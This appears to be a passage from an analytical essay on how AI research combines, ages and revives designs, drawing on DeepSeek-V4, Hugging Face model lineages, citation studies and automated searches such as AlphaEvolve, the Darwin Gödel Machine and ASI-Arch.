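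DeepSeek-V4's main novelty is a way to handle very long texts with less computation and memory. A standard model compares each new token with a stored record of every earlier one, which takes a great deal of both at a million tokens. DeepSeek-V4 compresses this record in two ways, in alternating layers. One kind of layer turns every four tokens into one entry, so a million tokens become 250,000 entries, and then uses only the 1,024 most relevant. The other turns every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all of the roughly 7,800 entries that result. Both also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. At a million tokens, the model needs 27% of the computation per token that its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, needed, and 10% of the memory for earlier tokens.

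The engineers also invented a remedy for sudden failures in training, called Anticipatory Routing. It chooses the experts for each token using a slightly older copy of the model's parameters. They say it works but that they don't yet understand why.

### Weights, code, data and outputs

Developers can also reuse a finished model's weights, which are most of its parameters. DeepSeek-V4 isn't an example, since its model card lists "N/A" under model dependencies (DeepSeek, 2026). But the practice is common on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, where developers can record which model theirs came from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these records to draw family trees from a set of 1.86 million models.

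Developers who fine-tune a model copy its weights and modify them by training on new data. Those who quantise a model store its weights less precisely, so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. In both cases the new model has one parent, so k is 1. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, but Laufer and colleagues found that merges are much rarer.

Most of the family trees are shallow. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 146 recorded descendants. Five of its 18 direct children are fine-tuned and the rest are quantised, and only two of the 18 have children of their own. The whole dataset records 191,072 cases of fine-tuning, and in 40,922 of them the parent was itself fine-tuned. The average fine-tuned model has therefore produced only about 0.2 fine-tuned models. A few lineages are nearly 40 generations deep, but at that average most would soon die out without new base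 models. The true average is probably higher, because many developers don't record a parent and recent models have had little time to produce descendants.

Download figures also suggest that long chains of reuse are uncommon. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 21% of downloads go to fine-tuned models and 16% to models with further general training, but only 7% go to models derived in two or more rounds.

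Developers often copy code outright. When Hugging Face published *Don't Repeat Yourself*, its Transformers library, a shared collection of code for running and training models, contained more than 50 near-copies of the same attention code, and new models were often identical to existing ones "besides a small logical tweak". The library has a million lines and supports more than 400 architectures, according to a later post, *Maintain the unmaintainable* (2025). Tens of thousands of other projects use it.

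Contributors to Hugging Face's Transformers library can now inherit code from existing models instead of copying it. Hugging Face's *Add a model with modular transformers* tells them which existing model to take each component from, and recommends a tool that finds the most similar code already in the library. Hugging Face's *The Transformers Library* describes a goal of reducing the new code for a model from 2,000 to 10,000 lines down to about 400 to 600. If that goal is realistic, at least 70% of the code for a typical new model used to repeat what the library already had.

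Shared code also makes new designs usable sooner. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) announced that two open-source programs could run the model and train it further on the day of its release, although their developers had to write new systems for its unusual attention mechanism.

Datasets can be copied too, but a model only learns from them. DeepSeek's engineers built the new model's training data, more than 32 trillion tokens, by extending the data for DeepSeek-V3. The model in the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) reuses both weights and data. It starts from the weights of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super and adds about 712 million tokens of training, some of it on Welsh legislation and parliamentary proceedings. About 52 million of those tokens come from an existing Nemotron chat dataset.

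Newer models also learn from the outputs of older ones. DeepSeek-V4's engineers first trained more than ten specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The final model then wrote its own answers, and at each token it learned to match the probabilities that the relevant specialist gave to every possible next token. No weights were copied from the specialists to the final model. The engineers made all the specialists by nearly the same method, so they are not independent designs.

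### Which of these count towards k?

DeepSeek-V4 has no parents if we count copied weights, more than ten if we count teachers and 17 if we count components. None of these numbers is k, which Solé and colleagues define as the number of earlier innovations required to trigger a new one. The component count may include some that weren't required, because DeepSeek's engineers say they kept many proven components only to reduce risk. They plan to strip the architecture down to its essentials in future versions.

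Most of the components were also already combined in DeepSeek's previous models. A fairer count treats DeepSeek-V3.2 as one ingredient and adds only what the engineers took from elsewhere or from separate papers of their own. That gives about nine ingredients: DeepSeek-V3.2, Muon, hyper-connections, hash routing, attention sinks, the window of recent tokens, a cap on SwiGLU's values, on-policy distillation and quantisation-aware training.

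Engineers build on a previous model because components that work well separately can fail together. For example, DeepSeek-V4 saves memory by using each stored entry both to find relevant text and to supply its content. As a result, position information from rotary position embedding leaks into the output, and the engineers had to add a reverse rotation to correct this. Their new attention mechanism also broke the assumptions behind the standard method of managing a model's memory, so they designed a different method.

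Muon has needed a different fix in almost every setting. It can make attention scores grow until training becomes unstable. In *Kimi K2* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot introduced QK-Clip, which shrinks the weights responsible whenever a score gets too high. *Motif 3* (2026) used the same fix, but DeepSeek's engineers did not need it because their attention design let them normalise the inputs directly. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Image Generators with Better Representations* (2026) took both Muon and expert layers from language models. The usual remedy in language models only partly stopped the instability in the image generators, so the researchers switched to a variant that keeps the size of the weights and of each update fixed. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) reports another problem.

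A rough calculation, which is not from these papers, shows why such clashes favour small changes. Suppose any two components have a 90% chance of working together. Seventeen components form 136 pairs, so 17 chosen at random would all be compatible only about once in 1.7 million attempts. But replacing one component in a working set of 17 creates only 16 new pairs, so it succeeds about 19% of the time.

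Many papers therefore change one part of a standard recipe. *MuonGS* (2026), for example, introduces a new version of Muon and tests it in models whose attention, shortcuts and dataset are borrowed. The borrowed parts are only a test bed, so k is 1. Complete models can be just as close to their predecessors. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a larger model with the same architecture as Nemotron 3 Super. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of the company's earlier Kimi Linear with one new component, compressed expert layers, which Nemotron 3 Ultra also uses. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, Moonshot replaced the attention in 24 of the 93 layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention.

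| New design | Starting point | Main additions | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuonGS | Muon | A new way to control the size of weights | 1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nemotron 3 Super | Greater size | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Linear | Greater size, compressed expert layers | 2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek's sparse attention | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Eight earlier designs and a new form of attention | about 9 |

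Even these counts may be too high. The equations raise the usable stock to the power k, which is right only if each of the k ingredients could be any design in the stock. Moonshot was always likely to build Kimi K3.1 Pro on Kimi K3, so it freely chose only the added component. If a company always starts from its latest model and adds one design, its options grow in proportion to the stock, as they do when k is 1.

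If a recipe has six parts with ten alternatives for each, a million recipes are possible, but there are only 54 ways to change one part of a given recipe. Doubling the alternatives to 20 for each part multiplies the number of possible recipes by 64, to 64 million, but only about doubles the number of one-part changes, to 114. Because full training runs are expensive, researchers never try most of the possible recipes.

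My estimate of one or two for most AI research is based on a few cases, not a sample of papers. It matters a lot because at k = 1 growth is at most exponential, even without ageing. Large releases such as DeepSeek-V4 have a higher k, but they are far rarer than papers that change one thing.

### New parts or new combinations?

US patents offer a useful comparison. The technology codes that Youn and colleagues studied cover only what is relevant to an invention's novelty, not everything it uses, so the number of codes on a patent is closer to k than a count of its parts would be. In the nineteenth century nearly half of all patents had a single code, but by 2010 only about 12% did, so inventions seem to combine more technologies than they used to.

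About 40% of the patents don't introduce a new combination of codes, and these usually refine an existing one. AI has both new combinations and refinements. Kimi K3.1 Pro combines designs from two companies, while Nemotron 3 Ultra is a larger version of an existing combination.

Inventors also leave most combinations untried. The patent office had about 161,000 codes, which form roughly 13 billion pairs. The ten million or so patents granted by early 2019 would cover less than 0.1% of these even if each used a different pair. Youn and colleagues found that inventors don't choose combinations at random, and that about half of recent patents with several codes combine technologies from a single broad class. Even the patent for recombinant DNA has 20 of its 24 codes in one class. DeepSeek-V4 is probably narrower still, since nearly all of its components come from research on machine learning.

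AI seems to gain new parts more often than patented technology does, but this depends on how broadly we define a part. New patent codes have long been rare, whereas about half of the 17 components of DeepSeek-V4 date from 2023 or later. However, the 2017 transformer already had attention, positional encodings, normalisation, residual connections and an optimiser. An examiner with one code for each of these would find few new parts in DeepSeek-V4, and might conclude that AI research had also stopped producing them.

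### What companies keep to themselves

Researchers can combine only the designs they have access to. Some companies publish a lot, and their designs spread quickly. DeepSeek's sparse attention, from 2025, was in Moonshot's model by November 2026. Raschka also lists a model, GLM-5.3-Flash, that combines attention designs from both companies with DeepSeek's hyper-connections.

Other companies offer their models only as a service, and keep the weights, code and training data hidden. According to boringbot's *DeepSeek V4 architecture deep dive*, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes its models' components in comparable detail. Even companies that release weights may still withhold other information. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, it had not disclosed the training data and methods, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, though it promised a technical report. DeepSeek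 describes its training data only in general terms.

If companies keep their designs secret, each can combine only its own, which delays the explosion in the pairwise model. The following calculation, which is not from a paper, gives a rough idea of the delay. In the example from the first section, 1,000 shared designs produce 100 new ones a year and the explosion comes in year 10. If five companies each hold 200 of those designs and share nothing, each produces four new designs a year, or 20 in total, and the explosion comes in year 50.

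Partial secrecy reduces output much less at first. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 designs are public and each company has 80 private ones. The only missing pairs are those that combine private designs from two companies, so together the companies can still produce about 87 new designs a year. But if they keep all the new designs secret, the private share of the stock grows and the loss approaches that of complete secrecy.

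With k = 2, secrecy delays an explosion without preventing it, because each company's own stock of designs keeps growing. With k = 1, secrecy has no effect on the total, because no design has to be combined with one from another company. Secrecy is also incomplete in practice, since employees who change jobs take their knowledge with them. A secretive company can still use everything that others publish, so it may have more designs to combine than its open competitors.

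## How quickly do AI designs fall out of use, and do they return?

The age of the papers AI researchers cite gives a first estimate of how long designs stay in use. In *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023), Singh, Rungta and colleagues analysed about 71,500 papers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. About 62% of the works those papers cite came from the previous five years, and only about 17% were more than ten years old.

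This is close to an exponential decline, with a slightly longer tail. If 38% of citations go to work more than five years old, an exponential decline would leave 38% of that 38%, or about 14%, going to work more than ten years old. The tail is more obvious in newer topics. According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), papers from 2025 on reward models, which score another model's answers during training, cite work that is 3.6 years old on average. About 62% of their citations go to papers less than two years old, compared with 43% for an exponential with the same average. These papers mostly cite very new work, but a few much older citations raise the average.

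Conference papers may also understate how quickly the leading companies abandon old designs. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, compared papers at ten top AI conferences up to 2022 and found that industry-funded papers cite newer work than papers without funding.

Many papers cite a design without using it, though. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, separated papers that used a language model as part of their method from papers that only mentioned it. Of 108,514 papers that cited one of 62 models, 22,504 used it. Use typically rose to a peak and then fell. Models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, those from 2022 after two, and those from 2023 after 18 months. Trišović defines a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half its peak. This lifespan was 23% shorter with each successive release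 year.

The cut-off date may explain some of this shortening. The data end in 2025, so a model from 2023 can have a measured peak only if it peaked within about two years. But 57 of the 62 models had a measurable peak, so the study left out few that were still rising. A bigger limitation is that the data mostly cover scientists using models as tools, and a model can lose those users while engineers keep copying its architecture.

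*Paper Espresso* (2026) reports much faster turnover among research topics. The median AI topic took eight months to reach its largest share of papers, then only one month to lose half of that share. I give this figure little weight because a topic could qualify with as few as 15 papers. When monthly counts are that small, the peak is often due to chance, and chance alone would produce a sharp fall afterwards.

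### Years or newer papers?

Obsolescence can prevent an explosion if newer designs replace old ones, but can only delay it if designs expire with time. In the best-known test of this distinction outside patents, *Attention decay in science* (2015), Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues followed papers in medicine, molecular biology, chemistry and physics up to 2010. Citations to a typical paper peaked two to seven years after publication and then declined, in most cases more like an exponential than a power law.

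A paper's half-life here is the time until its yearly citations drop below half their peak for good. This half-life shrank steadily over the decades when measured in years, but stayed roughly constant when measured by the number of papers published in the field during that time, as displacement ageing predicts.

However, the result depends on how the half-life is defined. When Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues used the *first* time that citations fell below half the peak, the half-life was stable when measured in years and rose when measured in number of papers published, as calendar ageing predicts. They suggest that almost every paper loses attention early on, regardless of competition. That is plausible, and would mean that the first loss of interest depends on a paper's age while the final one depends on newer work. Their data don't include computer science.

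*Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) reports the age of references in papers posted to a large preprint server from 2013 to 2022. In machine learning, the median age of a reference fell from seven years in 2013 to four in 2022. Over the same period, the number of machine-learning papers posted per year rose from 696 to 13,754.

Neither calendar ageing nor displacement ageing fits these numbers by itself. Under pure calendar ageing, we might expect the median age to stay at seven years. Under pure displacement ageing, the number of papers newer than the median reference should stay the same, but it rose from at most about 5,000 in 2013, assuming that annual output was no higher in earlier years, to about 47,000 in 2022.

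### How much lifetimes would have to shrink

A mixture of calendar and displacement ageing can still stop an explosion if the displacement part is strong enough. The following condition is derived from the equations in earlier sections, not taken from a paper. Let R be the number of new designs per year, and suppose a design's average lifetime in years is proportional to R^(−ε). The exponent ε is 0 under calendar ageing and 1 under displacement ageing.

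A field loses designs at a rate of S divided by their lifetime, so losses are proportional to S × R^ε. Since R is μSᵏ, losses grow as S^(1+kε), while new designs grow as Sᵏ. New designs outrun the losses in a large field if

k(1 − ε) > 1

With pairs, ageing therefore prevents an explosion only if ε is at least ½, meaning that lifetimes fall by at least 29% whenever the pace of research doubles. If ε is lower, a field with enough designs still explodes, as it does under calendar ageing.

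The table applies this to the figures from Nguyen and Eger, using the median age of references as a stand-in for lifetime.

| Field, and how its pace is measured | Growth in pace, 2013–2022 | Median reference, 2013 | Median reference, 2022 | Implied ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, papers on the server | 20-fold | 7 years | 4 years | 0.19 |
| Computer vision, papers on the server | 22-fold | 7 years | 4 years | 0.18 |
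| NLP, papers on the server | 33-fold | 7.5 years | 3 years | 0.26 |
| NLP, submissions to the main conferences | 5-fold | 7.5 years | 3 years | 0.56 |

The two NLP rows differ so much because posting papers on the server became more common, which made its totals grow faster than research did. Correcting for this raises ε.

Rapid growth in a field creates a bias in the opposite direction, because when most papers are new, references get younger even if older papers don't become obsolete. If the machine-learning papers of 2022 had cited papers at random from all those posted in the field since 2013, the median reference would have been two years old, but it was actually four. Growth alone could therefore explain the fall from seven years to four.

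Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, argue that growth in the number of papers is not the main reason the citation age of NLP papers has fallen. In their data, it fell by 12.8% from its peak, or by 10.4% after they adjusted for the number of papers. But they adjusted by *dividing* the age by the logarithm of the number of papers. If newer papers displace older ones, the age *multiplied* by the number of papers per year should stay constant, so their adjustment doesn't test for displacement.

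Trišović's figures point towards stronger displacement. If lifespans fell by 23% a year, ε is above ½ unless the number of new models grew by more than about 69% a year. But the average paper may now displace less than it used to. Li, Lin and Wu (2024) found in *Displacing Science* that the share of journal articles that draw citations away from the work they cite fell from 50% in 1965 to 20% in 2020. They left out conference papers, which is how most machine-learning research is published.

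So ε for AI is probably between 0 and 1, but the evidence doesn't establish whether it is above or below ½. The difference matters only if k is 2 or more, which may not be true of much AI research.

### The births and deaths of ideas

Counting ideas directly avoids some of the problems with citations. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues analysed 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025 and treated every distinct noun in their titles and abstracts as an idea.

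An idea counts as established in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten use it the next. It is new in the first year it meets this test. The active ideas are all those that have ever been established, except those that are currently dead, meaning they have failed the test for three years in a row.

The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, and again after the transformer in 2017, but declined after each jump. Ideas also fell out of use in waves, sometimes after a delay. Lu and colleagues modelled the number of active ideas in each period with an S-shaped curve that levels off at an upper limit. Each breakthrough raised the limit, but the number of active ideas later fell below the fitted curve, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. Since the rise of large language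 models, the number has begun to bend downwards before reaching the new limit.

They attribute these declines to a loss of diversity. To measure how concentrated attention is, they used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few dominate. The coefficient stayed near 0.26 until 2017 and then rose to 0.33 within eight years. Citations also became more concentrated, rising from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69. Researchers made 918,862 recorded moves between AI, systems and theory, and 54% of these were into AI.

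In the displacement model, the usable stock levels off at a fixed ceiling. In these data, the ceiling rose with each breakthrough, and the stock then shrank. If breakthroughs keep raising the ceiling, displacement may hold back growth only between them. But this pattern rests on only three periods, and Lu and colleagues say the years since 2022 are too short for a definitive claim. The definition also requires papers from 2026 to count an idea as established in 2025, but the data end in December 2025. Any delay in adding recent papers to the database would also make the latest ideas look weaker than they are.

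A noun can also disappear from abstracts because everyone has adopted the idea. Few abstracts now mention residual connections, although nearly all large language models use them. Researchers also rename ideas, and an old noun can survive with a new meaning. The fixed threshold creates the opposite error. Ten papers are a much smaller share of the field today than in 1990, so an idea can lose most of its influence and still count as active.

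Lu and colleagues plot deaths as a curve but give no numerical death or reactivation rates, so their results don't yield a value for the ageing kernel. But their analysis of structural biology suggests that revivals can be important. After the release of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, the number of active ideas in the field grew much more strongly than the number of new ones. They think AlphaFold reopened research on proteins whose structures nobody had been able to solve, reviving ideas that were nearly dormant.

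### Designs that came back

Neural networks were themselves out of favour for decades before AlexNet. Since then, several designs within the field have declined and returned.

| Design | Early version | Why it lost ground | Return | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | It offered little benefit in small networks, and some experts received far more work than others | 2017 in research, widespread from about 2024 | Models became too expensive to run in full for every token, and engineers learned to balance the load |
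| Recurrent networks | 1980s, with the most successful version in 1997 | They process a text one token at a time, which makes training slow on parallel hardware | 2023–2024, with Mamba and xLSTM | Researchers found versions that train in parallel, and long texts made attention expensive |
| Linear attention | 2020 | It was worse at recalling details, and better software made standard attention faster | 2025, with Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear | Researchers improved its memory and combined it with layers of standard attention |

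The last two rows overlap because linear attention is a kind of recurrent network. It keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens and updates it with each new token, instead of keeping a growing record.

None of these designs returned unchanged. Engineers fixed the original weakness, or the alternative became more expensive, and usually both happened. Engineers also put the old design inside a transformer more often than they replaced the transformer with it, so each case is partly a revival and partly a new combination. These are famous successes, so we can't use them to estimate what share of abandoned designs returns.

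Wang, Foucart and Wan (2016), in *Comeback kids*, model when abandoned technologies return. In their model, each technology competes only with its closest rivals, and a few people are always trying old ones again. CDs replaced vinyl records, and digital music then replaced CDs. But digital music is a poor substitute for people who want a physical object, so vinyl could return.

One of their simulations has three technologies, each of which beats the one before it. The third eliminates the second, so the first survives. With a fourth technology, the fourth eliminates the third, so the second survives and eliminates the first.

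The AI cases don't fit this mechanism well, because recurrent networks returned while their rival, the transformer, was still dominant. They fit better with a more general argument by Wang and colleagues, that an old technology can't make a lasting return if the new leader still has the advantage that displaced it. Recurrent networks became competitive again only when they, like transformers, could be trained in parallel.

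Revivals can also change whether an explosion occurs. The calculation here is not from a paper. Take the earlier field in which each new design retires 0.05% of the usable stock, which keeps the stock below 2,000. Suppose that whenever a new design appears, each dormant design has a small chance λ (lambda) of returning:

dS/dN = 1 − γS + λ(N − S)

As dormant designs accumulate, more of them return, and the usable stock eventually becomes a fixed fraction of all designs. With pairs, this makes the explosion possible again. It comes after about 70 years if λ is a tenth of γ, and after about 520 years if λ is a hundredth of γ.

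This assumes that researchers search the whole archive, however large it becomes. If they instead revive one old design for every ten new ones, no matter how many are out of use, the ceiling rises only from 2,000 to 2,200 and there is no explosion. Human researchers are probably closer to the second case because they have limited time to read old papers.

### Forgotten or gone?

A design can fall out of use because researchers stop paying attention to it or because they can no longer obtain it. Citations mostly measure attention, and they exaggerate competition for it because reference lists have limited space. A new paper can replace an older one in the list without making the older method less usable. Mixture of experts attracted little interest for much of the period between 1991 and 2017, but anyone could still read the original paper and build one.

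Trained models are easier to lose. When a company withdraws a model that it offers only as a service, outsiders can no longer run it. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) compares the publication dates of 5,242 biomedical papers with the retirement dates of the models mentioned in their abstracts. Such mentions rose from 399 in 2023 to 4,570 in 2025, so more research depends on models that may disappear. The study treats models with open weights as never retiring, which is reasonable for the files, but someone still has to maintain the software that runs them.

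Retirement is probably a form of displacement, since companies tend to withdraw a model after they release a better one. Everyone else loses access to the old model, but the company can keep the weights and will still know how it built them. Across the field, designs therefore seem to age more often from lost attention than from retirement.

### Do AI systems reach older work?

An AI system that read the whole literature could in principle bring many forgotten designs back into use, but the evidence on which designs AI systems choose is mixed.

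Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed sentences containing citations from 1,746 NLP papers and asked six language models to write replacements with real references. The models cited older papers than the human authors had, but all 1,746 papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so that data couldn't have included the newest work. The researchers could also analyse only the references they found in a database, which were 87% of the human references but between 40% and 82% of the models'. This may have widened the age gap, because a model is more likely to cite an old and famous paper correctly.

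But in earlier experiments by Algaba and colleagues, described in *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), language models strongly favoured recent work. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) tracks scientists before and after they began using language models, and compares them with a control group that didn't use them. After starting, the users cited work that was about four and a half months newer on average, though they were also 11.9% more likely to cite books. Some of them may have taken up AI when they moved into a newer topic, which would have made their references newer anyway.

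These findings are compatible if models recall older papers from memory but help people find newer ones when connected to a search engine. Either way, the age differences matter less for revivals than the kind of old work the models choose. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the models picked papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors chose. A system that favors highly cited papers would mostly return to old designs that are still well known.

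## What happens when automated searches discard their older designs?

Researchers can study the effect of discarding old designs in an automated search, a program that repeatedly modifies existing designs, tests the results and builds on some of them. Nobody can rerun AI research with its old designs removed, but the programmers of a search decide how long each design stays available, so they can change that rule and compare the outcomes.

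The computing budget fixes how many designs a search can test, so the number of designs can't explode in any of these experiments. We can only use them to learn whether discarding old designs makes new ones better or worse.

### Removing the oldest

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) describes a search run at Google to design networks that recognise images. Each network is built by stacking copies of two kinds of module. The search chooses each module's operations from a list of eight and decides where each operation gets its input.

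It starts by training 100 random networks and measuring their accuracy. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw 25 networks at random from the 100.
2. Copy the layout of the most accurate one, usually with one random change.
3. Train the copy from scratch, measure its accuracy and add it to the population.
4. Remove the oldest network, however accurate it is.

The last step was new; a more common rule removes the least accurate of the 25. Under the new rule, a network can be a parent until 100 newer ones exist, however long that takes. This is displacement ageing with a usable stock of exactly 100. By the end of a run of 20,000 networks, 99.5% of them can no longer be parents, although the program keeps a record of them and can still pick any of them as the final winner.

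Real and colleagues compared removing the oldest network with removing the worst in five settings, using small networks. Removing the oldest gave significantly higher accuracy in four settings, but not in the fifth, where the runs were extremely short. In the two settings with the largest number of possible networks, every run that removed the oldest network beat every run that removed the worst. Larger experiments gave similar results, but there were only three.

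Real and colleagues suspect the explanation is luck. Training is partly random, so the same layout scores differently each time. If the search removes only the bad performers, a network with one lucky score can stay for the whole run and leave many copies. If it removes the oldest networks, a layout survives only through its copies, which have to score well when trained again. If a mediocre layout has a one in 100 chance of scoring well enough to become a parent, its chance of doing so twice in a row is one in 10,000.

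Real and colleagues tested the idea that discarding old designs helps when scores are noisy, using a toy problem without neural networks. The search had to find a string of all zeros, and each string's score was its share of zeros plus about as much random noise as they saw in real training. Removing the oldest string was never worse than removing the lowest-scoring one, and it was clearly better when the strings were long. They call this circumstantial evidence, which seems right. If they are correct, discarding old designs helps most when test results are noisy, and there would be less reason to discard a design whose score is exact.

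In this algorithm, the population size is also the length of the memory. Real and colleagues tried populations of 20, 64 and 100, and got the best result with 100. But they changed the number of networks drawn in step 1 at the same time and tried nothing above 100, so we can't tell whether a longer memory would have been better.

### Keeping every working design

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a search that never discards a working design. The designs are coding agents, which are language models with tools to read, write and run code. The search begins with one simple agent. At each step, a language model reads the records of an agent's failed tasks and suggests an improvement, which the agent makes by rewriting its own code. The new agent joins a permanent archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The language model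 inside the agents doesn't change.

The chance that an agent becomes a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the share of test tasks it solves and n is the number of working agents already made from it. The first factor favours strong agents, and the second favours those that the search has rarely tried. For example, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine working children has about the same chance as one that solves 20% and has none. An old agent loses priority when it has many children of its own, but its chance never reaches zero.

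Zhang and colleagues ran versions with different rules for choosing the parent. The table gives the share of tasks solved after 80 steps on the benchmarks SWE-bench (real problems in Python software) and Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages).

| Which agent the search modifies | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent in the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the best so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
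| Always the latest working one, with no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| None (the initial agent) | 20.0% | 14.0% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine made almost no progress without its archive. This is compatible with Google's result because the two experiments removed very different things. The image search always had 100 networks to choose from, and it chose good ones. Without its archive, the Darwin Gödel Machine kept only one agent and could not undo a bad change.

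About 17 of the 27 points that the archive added on SWE-bench came from being able to return to the best agent. The other 10 came from access to the rest of the archive. Two of the final winner's ancestors, at steps 4 and 56, scored below their parents, so a search that always modified the best agent would have abandoned that line of descent.

I'm less sure of those last 10 points than of the first 17. On Polyglot, the corresponding gap is 8 points, or only four tasks out of 50. The full version was fairly stable there, averaging 40.7% over three runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. When Zhang and colleagues tested its best agent on the whole Polyglot benchmark, however, it solved 30.7% of the tasks, compared with 14.2% for the initial agent. The budgets also differed, at about $22,000 for a full run on SWE-bench and about $10,000 for a run without the archive.

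A research field drops old designs gradually, but none of these versions dropped agents that way. We would learn more about ageing from a run that kept only the latest 20 agents.

Later systems choose which agents to develop further in other ways. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how productive its descendants are. Under such a rule, an old agent with a mediocre score can still rate highly if its descendants are productive.

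### Keeping the best of each kind

Many searches use a rule between these two. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each result, and a database stores the promising ones. The database's main purpose is to "optimally resurface previously explored ideas in future generations".

AlphaEvolve's database is inspired by MAP-Elites, a method that sorts programs into cells by features such as length and keeps the best program in each cell. A new program can replace only the program in its own cell, so an old program can stay indefinitely if no similar program is better. AlphaEvolve also borrows from "island" methods, which run several populations side by side and occasionally exchange programs between them.

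The number of cells limits the usable stock, as displacement does in the earlier models. Some searches store very few designs. The one in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) keeps an archive of 10 algorithms by default, plus up to 25 more across five islands.

These searches can also combine designs. AlphaEvolve gives the language model one program to modify and several others as inspiration, so k can be above 1. It is harder to tell how often the model combines them, because it may not use the extra programs.

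Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve, which uses this method, to more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, the first improvement in that setting for 56 years. The program that produced the matrix results needed 15 successive changes.

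The evidence is mixed on whether such a store is necessary. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports tests of an open-source search with parts removed or altered. MAP-Elites was "clearly necessary" for surpassing AlphaEvolve's results. Exchanging programs between islands helped, but too much exchange did harm by making the islands more alike.

But the search in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) has no such database. It keeps only its current best program and asks a language model to improve it. It broke ten records for packing circles, for a total of $28. A computer can check a packing precisely, so lucky scores are much less of a problem than in network training. The language model has also learned a great deal about optimisation from its training, which may partly replace a store of old programs. The best rule probably depends on the task, and a recent comparison of search programs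 is titled *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026).

### Fifty designs and a hundred papers

The search closest to ordinary AI research is ASI-Arch, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) present in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. It designs new forms of linear attention, which needs less compute than standard attention and returned to use in 2025. Language models propose a design, write the code, train a small network and analyse the result.

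ASI-Arch records every experiment but builds only on the 50 highest-scoring designs. It takes one of the top ten as the parent and shows the language model four from positions 11 to 50 as references. It also has about 150 summaries of ideas from roughly 100 research papers, and retrieves the three most relevant to the weaknesses it found in the last experiment. A paper's age doesn't affect whether the search retrieves it.

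Xu and colleagues used a language model to classify where each design's components came from. They compared all 1,773 designs with the 105 that did best in tests on larger networks.

| Source of the idea | All designs | The 105 best |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| Earlier experiments in the same search | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| The language model's own idea | 10.1% | 6.6% |

About half the ideas therefore came from a store whose entries do not expire. The most successful designs relied more than the others on the search's earlier results and less on original ideas. These shares are approximate because a language model can repeat something from its training data, which the classifier may then count as original.

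Old designs also stayed useful within the search. Among the successful designs that appeared after the first 900 experiments, about 78% had a parent from those first 900. According to a calculation that is not in the paper, the figure would be about 70% if successes came at an even rate and the search picked parents at random from everything built so far, so 78% does not indicate a strong preference for old designs. It does show that newer designs did not largely displace older ones, even though only 50 designs were available at a time.

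ASI-Arch's scoring rule helps explain this, because it compresses large improvements so that no single measure can dominate. After about 900 experiments, good designs had similar scores, so a new design had little advantage over an older one. Designs can stay in even a small pool for a long time if the search removes weak designs rather than old ones.

The improvements were modest. Xu and colleagues trained five of the designs at a larger scale and compared them with DeltaNet, the design the search started from. The best gained 0.97 percentage points on average across 14 tests, nearly three times the gain of Mamba2, a strong human-made design. The weakest gained only 0.07 points. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same numbers of experiments and successful designs, so it probably describes the same search rather than an independent replication.

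The strongest successor is the search in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), which needed only 63 evaluations to find a design that beat three recent ones. The new design starts from one of them, GDN2, and adds a second memory that gives every query the same context. The first memory then learns only what the second failed to predict. The design still performed well in networks with 1.3 billion parameters. ASI-Arch ran 28 times as many experiments, but the newer search could start from a better human design, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the search method itself improved.

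### Losing a program without losing its idea

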